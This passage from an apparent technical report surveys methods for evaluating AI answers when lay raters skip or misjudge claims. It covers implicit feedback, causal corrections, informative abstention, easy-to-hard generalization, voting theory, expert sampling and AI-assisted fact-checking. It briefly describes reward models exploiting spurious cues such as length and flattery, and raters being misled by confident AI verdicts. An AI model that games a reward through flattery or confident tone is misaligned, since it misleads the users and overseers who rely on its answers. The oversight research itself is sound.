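Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two language models to answer safely, and had an AI judge score the results. One, a version of Qwen2.5, scored 0.84 on the safety test HarmBench after training with the naive reward model, 0.91 with the best existing correction they tried, and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

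All these gains concern user preference, and none of the three ratings measures whether an answer is true, although a false answer may well get a low score for helpfulness. Because the feedback was simulated, the experiments also can't show whether real users' silence follows the assumed pattern.

ImplicitRM also assumes that positive feedback is always right, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real users sometimes click by mistake. Using the method to judge truth would require a much stronger assumption, that nobody ever copies a false claim. Suppose a patient copies a sentence falsely saying that clarithromycin makes warfarin leave the body faster. The patient may sincerely like the answer, so the copy is accurate evidence of preference but misleading evidence of truth. ImplicitRM would still treat it as certain, because the method corrects only for cases where users give no feedback.

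Even explicit preferences contain many doubtful labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 labels it examined in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, are noisy. Some of this noise may be honest disagreement, since preferences are subjective. But the paper adds that disagreement is higher for complex or ambiguous prompts, which are also the prompts lay raters are least likely to understand.

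### Causal methods for preference data

Other methods try to separate the features of an answer that cause people to prefer it from those that merely accompany that preference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who like jargon. The recorded ratings would link jargon with approval even if jargon didn't help other users.

An instrumental variable can separate the effect of jargon on approval from the effect of user expertise. Such a variable affects the outcome only by changing the thing under study, here the amount of jargon. For example, a developer could randomly add a hidden instruction to use technical terms. Suppose this raises the share of answers with jargon from 20% to 70%, and the share that users approve from 60% to 65%. The instruction added jargon to half the answers and raised approval by 5 points overall, so jargon raised approval by about 10 points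 in those answers. Random assignment makes experts equally common in the groups with and without the instruction. The calculation fails if the instruction also changes something else that users care about, such as length.

Frauen and colleagues cite a framework by Xia and others that uses an instrumental variable to remove confounding during alignment. The framework is meant to make text less biased, not to measure truth. In the jargon example, too, the result would be an accurate estimate of how much people like jargon, but it wouldn't show whether the technical sentences are correct.

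Other causal methods similarly target readers' reactions or preferences. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) trains on readers' responses to individual texts instead of comparisons between two texts. If certain texts tend to reach friendlier readers, a model could wrongly attribute the friendly responses to the wording. The paper's method, causal preference optimization, aims to correct for this so that the trained model writes text that causes the desired response. Wang, Pan and colleagues target user preference and propose training reward models on clicks and copies from ordinary use.

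*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to stop reward models from relying on spurious cues, such as an answer's length or how much it flatters the user. The models still learn from preferences, but the method could indirectly help them favor true answers. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowdworkers tended to choose long answers with major errors over short correct ones, and a reward model that ignored length would no longer learn that tendency. But it would have no new way to detect an error, such as a reversed enzyme effect, in an answer with the same length and tone as a correct one.

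Frauen and colleagues also mention methods that use response time as an additional signal. A rater who approves a page of pharmacology after ten seconds probably hasn't checked it, so response times might help identify claims the rater effectively left unrated. A slow verdict is harder to interpret, because the rater may have been checking the answer or struggling to understand it.

### When blanks carry information

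Blanks have so far been a source of bias, but in some tasks an analyst can learn from where they occur. Ahfock and McLachlan (2019) show in *An Apparent Paradox* that a classifier trained on partly labelled data can outperform one trained on the same data with every label filled in.

One example comes from flow cytometry, a technique for measuring individual cells. Experts had sorted the cells into types by hand, and most of the cells they left unclassified lay near the boundaries between types. Suppose a measurement from 0 to 100 separates two types, with the true dividing line at 50, and experts skip most cells between 45 and 55. Labels in that range would do little to locate the line exactly, since cells of both types are common there. Knowing which cells the experts skipped is more useful, because the line should run through the middle of them.

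Ahfock and McLachlan model the chance of a blank with a logistic function. In one of their settings it is

P(blank) = σ(3 − k d²),

where d is the logarithm of the odds that an item belongs to one class instead of the other. On the boundary, d is zero and the chance of a blank is 95%. The number k determines how quickly blanks become rarer away from the boundary.

They compare classifiers by their excess error, which is the error rate minus the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. The table gives their theoretical results for large samples from two equally common classes whose averages are two standard deviations apart. The second column follows from the formula.

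| k | Chance of a blank if one class is 73% likely | Share of items left blank | Excess error compared with complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 87% | About 2 times higher |
| 0.5 | 92% | 54% | 4 times lower |
| 1 | 88% | 39% | 6.4 times lower |
| 5 | 12% | 18% | 14.8 times lower |
| 10 | 0.1% | 13% | 20.9 times lower |

The positions of blanks concentrated near the boundary provide more information than the missing labels would have, but widely spread blanks, as in the first row, reveal little about the boundary and don't make up for the lost labels. In Ahfock and McLachlan's formula, the information in the partly labelled data equals the information in the complete data, minus what the missing labels would have added, plus what the pattern of blanks adds. A classifier that ignores the pattern doesn't get that added information, so it always does worse than one with complete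 labels.

These blanks are "missing at random" given an item's measurements. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan point out that, under Rubin's theory, analysts can ignore how the blanks arose only if the process behind them also shares no parameters with the model they want to fit. Analysts often overlook this second condition, which fails here because the same boundary determines both the classes and the blanks.

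The large gains depend on strong assumptions, namely that the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, that the logistic formula for blanks is correct, and that every label the experts give is correct. The experts must also hesitate where the classes are hard to tell apart.

That last assumption is the weakest one for AI answers. A lay rater skips the claim about clarithromycin because they don't know pharmacology, but a pharmacist could easily rate it. The blank therefore reflects the limits of the rater's knowledge and has little to do with whether the claim is borderline. A model that treated every blank as a borderline case would give unfamiliar claims about a 50% chance of being true. This happens to work in the 1,000-claim example, where 52% of the unrated claims are true, but it would be badly wrong if 90% of them were true.

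The idea fits better when the raters are specialists who skip claims because the evidence is mixed. A rating form could distinguish the reasons for skipping a claim by offering "I don't know this subject" and "the evidence is unclear" as separate options.

### A replay with real abstentions

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan extended this theory to active learning, in which a program chooses which items to send to a rater. The rater may label an item or abstain. The information the program can expect from a request has two parts:

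- the chance that the rater answers, multiplied by the information in the label
- the information in whether the rater answers at all

The second part is large when the rater could easily either answer or abstain, and when a small change to the classifier would noticeably change the predicted chance of an answer. It is zero if the rater always answers or never does. The program also has to discount whatever the rater's general reluctance to answer could explain. In a worked example with two classes, whether the rater responds to an item exactly on the boundary gives no direct information about the classifier, because uncertainty peaks there and shifting the boundary slightly hardly changes it. The informative responses and abstentions come from items some way to either side.

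Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan tested the method on people by replaying the consumer complaints that ten raters had sorted into six categories. They kept each rater's actual abstentions but replaced the labels the rater had given with the reference categories. Each run began with 300 randomly chosen complaints, and the program could then query up to 600 more.

The table shows the error rate on complaints held back for testing, averaged over the ten raters and 30 runs.

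| How the program chose complaints | 150 more requests | 300 | 450 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 26.0% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Most uncertain category first | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| Value of the label, discounted for abstention | 25.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Value of both the label and the response | 25.8% | 24.3% | 23.5% | 23.1% |

The method that also learns from abstentions had the lowest error only at the two largest budgets. At those budgets, its error was about 0.12 percentage points lower than that of the method that only discounts for abstentions, or roughly one complaint in 870. The difference was statistically significant, but at 600 requests only one of the ten raters showed a significant gain when analysed alone. At the smallest budget, asking about the most uncertain complaints worked better. At the largest, the method's lead over that simple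 rule was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This comparison can't show how much of the small gain came from the abstentions, because the two methods also differ in other calculations. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan isolated that contribution in simulations. They found a clear benefit in one of six settings with informative abstention, where excess error fell by 23%. The excess was already tiny, so the overall error rate fell by only about 0.01 percentage points.

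Unlike the preference methods, this one is meant to find a correct answer, the complaint's true category. But it assumes that every label a rater returns is correct, and the replay met this assumption by using the reference categories in place of the raters' own labels. Those labels can be wrong, and the replay doesn't show whether any of the gain would remain if the program had to learn from wrong labels as well as missing ones. Wrong labels are the more serious problem when lay raters approve confident technical claims.

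### From easy material to hard material

A developer could also train only on the claims that raters can check and hope that what the model learns carries over to the unrated ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization.

The best-known encouraging results come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024), which compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, testing both on hard questions. Easy training data recovered 70–100% of the improvement that hard data gave over no supervision. For instance, if training on hard questions raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, training on easy ones would raise it to between 71% and 80%. Easy data could work better than hard data when the hard data had more labeling errors or cost more to collect. This is an argument for having lay raters judge well the parts they understand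 instead of guessing at the rest.

Hase and colleagues also list reasons for caution. The benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty is large. They could test only questions that people had already answered reliably, so the results don't cover questions that nobody can label. The models may also have seen some of the hard questions, with answers, in their original training data.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and colleagues trained reward models on easy mathematics problems and used them to score solutions to hard ones. One reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct, another judges each step, and a third learns from both kinds of data. According to a summary by Kordi, Nayak and colleagues in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Sun and colleagues observed that reward models can generalize from easy to hard problems even where models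 that write the solutions do not.

This is the most relevant success so far because its target is truth, or at least mathematical correctness. But the training labels were based on correct answers, not on what a lay reader found convincing. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject. Hard problems often consist of many steps that also occur in easy ones, so an evaluator that can check algebra can already check parts of them. In medicine, by contrast, knowing that patients should watch for bruises doesn't help an evaluator work out what an antibiotic does to a liver enzyme.

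More recent evidence on generalization is less encouraging. Kordi and colleagues took six sets of test questions in subjects such as mathematics and science. They measured each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using item response theory, a method also applied to exams. They then split each set into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Models did best on levels next to the one they had trained on. Their performance declined as the gap grew, and sometimes fell below that of the same model without the extra training.

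Kordi and colleagues also found that what is hard for people is often not hard for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems, but at −0.08 in another. A claim that baffles a lay rater may therefore be easy for a model trained on many pharmacology textbooks, and the difference in difficulty between claims the rater can check and claims they can't could be smaller for the model than it looks. A claim that seems simple to the rater could also be hard for the model. However, Kordi and colleagues tested models that answer questions, not reward models, so their result doesn't directly contradict that of Sun and colleagues.

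*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods for getting true answers out of models on tasks people can't supervise, including methods that train on easy examples. It built datasets with three difficulties that real tasks are likely to have. Some contained a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth, some had many more examples of one kind than another, and some posed questions the model could not settle.

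Every prompting and probing method in the study performed worse when the data had a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth. (A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.) Some also performed worse on unbalanced data, and many were overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped with some of the misleading features but didn't fully solve the problem.

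Ratings of partly understood answers could easily have all three difficulties. Confident wording is conspicuous, and raters are known to reward it. The ratings in the 1,000-claim example are also unbalanced, with 624 true claims and 76 false ones. A model that approved everything would be correct on 89% of the rated claims but only 52% of the unrated ones. Some medical claims also have no settled answer. The paper warns that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct labels.

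Few studies have tested reward models on this question directly. Zeng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models trained on mathematics performed poorly in other subjects. Their test mainly changed the subject rather than the difficulty, while a lay rater who moves from general advice to pharmacology faces a change in both. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a reward model only on claims that lay raters could check, then compared its scores with specialists' verdicts on the claims they skipped. Such a test could reuse the paired true and false claims from the experiment proposed earlier. A reward model that relied on tone would choose the true version about half the time.

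## Specialists, AI assistance and follow-up checks

Instead of modelling the missing verdicts, a project can collect them. This costs more per claim, but the project may not need many.

### Raters who know different subjects

Suppose the 300 unrated claims in the 1,000-claim example consist of 200 about pharmacology and 100 about medical statistics. A pharmacist who judges the first 200 correctly narrows the range of possible truth rates from 30 percentage points to 10. A second pharmacist can't narrow it further, but a statistician can reduce it to zero. Every kind of claim therefore needs at least one competent rater, however many raters cover the other subjects.

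Averaging several raters' scores cancels out mistakes only if they err independently and are right more often than wrong. If five raters each have a 40% chance of misjudging a claim, a majority of them will misjudge it 32% of the time. But if confident wording gives each lay rater a 60% chance of approving a false claim, a majority of five will approve it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

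Raters often make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had crowdworkers check 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's chatbot, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 80.6%. If raters had been equally accurate on every sentence and had erred independently, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The most likely explanation for the shortfall is that some sentences were too hard for most of their raters.

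Specialists also share blind spots. Ten pharmacists who learned from the same textbook may all repeat its errors. Some claims also involve more than one field, such as a claim about how warfarin affects a patient with a rare liver disease. A panel with a specialist in each field may still have nobody who can settle such a claim.

### When uninformed raters should abstain

A specialist's verdict can also be outweighed by everyone else's. Political scientists have studied the same problem in elections. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment that came first on the ballot. The effort of getting to the polls can't explain the difference. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) showed that a poorly informed voter may do best to abstain even when voting takes no effort.

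In their example, voters choose between the status quo and a new policy, which is better only if it turns out to be cheap. Everyone thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be expensive, but at least one voter knows the actual cost. An uninformed voter should abstain if the other uninformed voters do, because voting could affect the result only by cancelling out the vote of a lone informed voter. If the uninformed all voted for the status quo instead, one of their votes could change the result only when somebody had voted for the new policy. Only informed voters who know the policy is cheap would do that, so an uninformed vote for the status quo would matter only when it was a mistake.

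More generally, Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that an uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for the two candidates strictly prefers to abstain. Informed voters who want the right result all vote for the right candidate, so a candidate who is behind by one vote is more likely to be the wrong one. An extra vote is then more likely to rescue the wrong candidate than the right one.

Suppose a pharmacist and ten lay raters vote on a false claim about a liver enzyme. If the lay raters guess at random, the majority rejects the claim 62% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of approving it because it is stated confidently, the majority rejects it only 15% of the time. If the lay raters abstain, the pharmacist decides and the verdict is always right.

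This result depends on several assumptions:

- informed voters know the truth with certainty
- uninformed voters know that they are uninformed, and want the group to be right
- the majority decides, with ties broken at random

If the pharmacist might be wrong, lay raters can make the group less accurate by abstaining. When the pharmacist is right 70% of the time and each of the ten lay raters is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote of all eleven will be right 77% of the time. *Aggregating Information by Voting* considers voters with many levels of expertise, whose choice to vote or abstain depends on how much they know compared with others. In a small group, a person can reasonably expect to be among the best informed.

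Some people seem to abstain for the reasons the theory gives. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) reports on 240 small elections in which the share of informed voters ranged from none to over 70%. Turnout and the quality of the decisions closely matched the theory. In some elections, partisans always supported one option, and uninformed voters partly offset this bias by voting for the other. A rater who approves every technical claim is like one of these partisans, but an annotation project can remove such raters rather than rely on others to offset their bias.

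Annotation projects have less reason to trust their raters to judge when to abstain. In the sorting experiment with film plots, raters abstained least on the texts they most often got wrong. Projects also usually pay raters whether or not the group reaches the right verdict. If no specialist sees a claim and everyone else abstains, no one scores it.

### One question for a randomly chosen specialist

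Some questions are too broad for any one specialist. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking each specialist only about their own field. A cardiologist who doesn't know which disease a patient has may still be able to rule out heart disease.

The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each of which belongs to a different field. For each question, the project

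1. picks one option at random and sends the question to the specialist in that field,
2. asks the specialist whether that option is the answer, and
3. records it as correct if the specialist says yes and as excluded if the specialist says no.

To estimate an AI system's accuracy A from the exclusions, let q be the share of its predictions that avoid the excluded option. A correct prediction always avoids it. A wrong prediction matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. Therefore

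q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2) / (K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If there are four options and 90% of predictions avoid the excluded one, the system's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The exclusions expose a third of its wrong answers, or 10% of all its answers.

The formula works because the project assigns specialists at random. Every question has the same 1-in-K chance of reaching the specialist who can confirm its answer, so the questions that end in an exclusion are a representative sample of all the questions. If specialists chose their own questions, the selection would be unknown, and they might mostly exclude absurd options that no AI system would pick. If an exclusion then exposed only a tenth of the wrong answers, q would be 97%, and the formula would put the system's accuracy at 91% instead of 70%.

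The specialists must also recognise the answers that belong to their own field. If they missed 5% of them, about 1.6% of the exclusions would be wrong in the four-option example. The formula triples any error in q, so the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to about 67%.

An exclusion contains less information than a correct answer. With K options and an accuracy of A, a project needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions as ordinary labels to reach the same precision. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

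Yin and colleagues tested the formula on question sets with known answers and used a computer to generate the exclusions from those answers. The table shows estimates of a language model's accuracy on general exam questions (MMLU-Pro), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The figures after ± are estimated standard errors in percentage points. Each set had 300 ordinary labels, except GPQA, which had 120.

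| Question set | Options | Accuracy on the full set | Ordinary labels | Same number of exclusions | Ordinary labels combined with K − 1 times as many exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |

Exclusions alone gave imprecise estimates, but adding them to ordinary labels reduced the standard error by about a quarter. Exclusions alone were close to useless when there were many options and accuracy was low. For example, on a set of 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, they gave an estimate of 10.8% with a standard error of 16.5 points.

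Because no human specialists took part, these experiments confirm the mathematics but can't show how reliably a cardiologist rules out heart disease. Yin and colleagues mention biased or uncertain specialists and overlapping fields as complications and point to existing variants of the method that might handle these problems.

Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better workflows, the sequences of steps that a language model follows to answer a question. The resulting workflows outperformed hand-designed ones on three question sets. On GPQA, one search method reached 47.2% accuracy with q as the score and 42.4% with the corrected estimate. On medical abstracts, the corrected estimate did better, with 67.8% against 61.6%. They attribute the difference to the noise that the formula adds. But the formula never changes which of two workflows scores higher on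 the same labels, so the difference must come from how the search uses the size of the scores, or from chance.

Evaluating an expert-level answer is rarely like marking a multiple-choice question, though some tasks have a similar structure. When software fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs. A single claim is either true or false, so ruling out one option establishes the other, and the formula adds nothing. Random assignment is still useful because it lets the project decide which claims get a verdict.

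### Checking a random sample of the blanks

A project that already has ratings can have experts check a random sample of the claims that raters skipped. Suppose experts check 60 of the 300 skipped claims and find that 31 (51.7%) are true. This implies about 155 true claims among the 300. Adding the 624 claims that raters marked true gives 779 out of 1,000, an estimated truth rate of 77.9% with a standard error of about 2 points. The actual rate in this example is 78%.

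Sixty checks are enough for this precision because the experts check only claims that have no verdict from the raters. If they had ignored the raters and checked 60 claims drawn from all 1,000, the standard error would have been more than 5 points. However, the method relies on the raters' 700 verdicts being correct, so it would be sensible for experts to check some of those too.

The sample also tests whether the ratings of hard claims were missing at random, which no analysis of the original ratings could do. If they were, about 84% of the unrated hard claims would be true, and the experts should have found about 50 true claims instead of 31. A gap that large is almost impossible by chance.

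Experts can check different kinds of claims at different rates, as long as the project sets and records the rates. Suppose 100 of the 300 unrated claims give a dosage, and experts check 40 of those and 20 of the other 200. Each checked dosage claim then represents 2.5 claims, and each of the others represents 10. If the experts find 16 true dosage claims and 12 true claims of other kinds, the estimate for all 300 is 16 × 2.5 + 12 × 10 = 160 true claims, which gives a truth rate of 78.4% across rated and unrated claims together. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the project already knows the probabilities.

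Choosing these rates well can save a lot of expert time. Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Causal Annotations*, worked with a nonprofit that wanted to know whether its street outreach helped homeless clients find housing. The evidence was in caseworkers' notes, and experts could read only some of them. In the researchers' method, experts label a random batch first, and the results are used to choose the rates for a second batch, with more labels where outcomes are uncertain. On simulated, retail and outreach data, the method needed 43–91% fewer labels than random sampling to get equally narrow confidence intervals. The researchers were estimating the effect of a programme, so the savings might be different for a truth rate.

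*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) describes two requirements for similar methods that also apply to a follow-up sample. Each text must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and an expert who reads a selected text must be able to label it correctly. In the paper's example, the second requirement fails when a definition of protest depends on the size of the crowd and a news report doesn't mention it, a problem that more expertise won't solve.

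If the experts can't decide some of the sampled claims, the sample gives a range for the truth rate instead of a single estimate. For example, if they find 26 of the 60 claims true and 25 false but can't settle the other nine, between 26 and 35 are true. The overall truth rate is then between 75.4% and 79.9%, before allowing for sampling error, which is still much narrower than the original range of 62.4% to 92.4%. According to Mamaev and colleagues, one existing approach takes the vote of a panel of experts as the answer and adds the panel's disagreement to the estimate's uncertainty.

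### Adding an AI judge to the sample

An AI judge can help a project learn more from a small expert sample. Suppose the judge labels all 300 unrated claims and approves 216 of them, or 72%. Among the 60 that experts checked, it approved 43, but only 31 were true, so it overstated the sample's truth rate by 12 claims out of 60, or 20 percentage points. Subtracting 20 points from 72% gives an estimated 52%, or 156 true claims out of 300, and an overall truth rate of 78.0%.

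This is prediction-powered inference. One common version for estimating an average is the doubly robust formula given earlier, except that every claim has the same known chance of being checked.

A judge that wrongly approved 13 claims in the sample and wrongly rejected one would reduce the standard error of the overall truth rate only from 1.9 to 1.7 points. A judge that wrongly approved five and wrongly rejected one would reduce it to about 1.2. A less accurate judge improves precision less, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because the experts' verdicts correct its average error.

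A bad judge can make the estimate less precise than using the experts alone. Song and colleagues describe a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks towards 0 when the predictions are uninformative. When the sample is small, even PPI++ needs somewhat informative predictions. They cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the correlation between predictions and labels must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. For 60 labels, the threshold is 0.13.

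An older correction uses the same sample to estimate how often the judge approves true claims and how often it rejects false ones, then uses those rates to adjust its overall approval rate. In the example, the judge approved 30 of 31 true claims and rejected 16 of 29 false ones, so an estimated 52.3% of the unrated claims are true. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples.

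The original ratings can't replace the experts' random sample in either correction. Suppose 84 of the 100 hard claims that raters chose to judge were true, and the judge approved 88. Its error would be only 4 points because those claims were the familiar ones. Subtracting 4 points instead of 20 would give 68% for the unrated claims and an overall figure of 82.8%, almost 5 points too high.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

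AI systems can also give verdicts themselves. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and explained its verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the crowdworkers' majority vote.

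Crowdworkers still did better than the AI fact-checker where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

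This division of work uses a recorded rule, so an analyst knows why a sentence did or didn't get a human verdict. But human verdicts count only for sentences on which the fact-checker isn't confident. The reported accuracies imply that the fact-checker was wrong on about 236 sentences and was confident on about 125 of them. Better human raters for the uncertain sentences can't correct these confident errors. Experts would also have to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

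### Giving raters AI help

Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of using the same fact-checker to help human raters judge 280 sentences on which its confidence was low. Without help, individual raters were right on 67.3% of the sentences. With search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict from the AI system, they were right on 73.3%. No other form of help produced a significant improvement. When raters saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, they were right on 64.9%.

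Raters tended to follow the AI system when it was wrong, so more help wasn't better. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on about 85% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the sentences it had misjudged. Raters who saw only quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did no worse than unassisted raters on those it had misjudged. Offering raters a bonus for accuracy did not reduce their over-reliance on AI verdicts.

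In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of raters shown quotations was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, raising the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. However, people from earlier rounds could take part, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the result. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combined system reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Showing these raters everything, including the AI verdict and its confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

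The study can't show whether AI help led raters to judge more sentences or to judge them better. Raters could answer "can't confidently assess", but the instructions discouraged this answer and the analysis counted it as wrong. Suppose raters would give it for 10 of 100 sentences without help, but AI help makes them confident enough to guess. About five of the guesses will be right, so measured accuracy will rise by 5 points even though the raters understand the sentences no better. Jain and colleagues don't report how often raters gave this answer with and without help, so we can't tell how much of the 6-point gain from quotations came from such guesses.

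In the 1,000-claim example, this kind of help would turn unrated claims into misjudged ones. Suppose raters see the AI judge's verdicts on the 300 claims they had skipped and adopt all of them. They would then have marked 624 + 216 = 840 claims true, for a score of 84%. That is closer to the truth rate of 78% than the original score of 89.1%, but with every claim rated, the analyst can no longer tell that raters had skipped any.

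The same thing can happen in a follow-up check. If the experts see the AI judge's verdicts and adopt them when unsure, their labels will share some of its errors, and the correction will be too small. If they adopt every verdict, the correction will be zero and the estimate will be 84% again. A project that uses experts to correct an AI judge should therefore record the experts' verdicts before showing them the judge's.

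The experiment proposed earlier, with paired true and false claims, could also test AI help if researchers randomly chose which claims came with it. If the help leads raters to judge more claims but doesn't make them better at telling true from false, the extra verdicts are no better than guesses, and the project would be better off leaving those claims blank.
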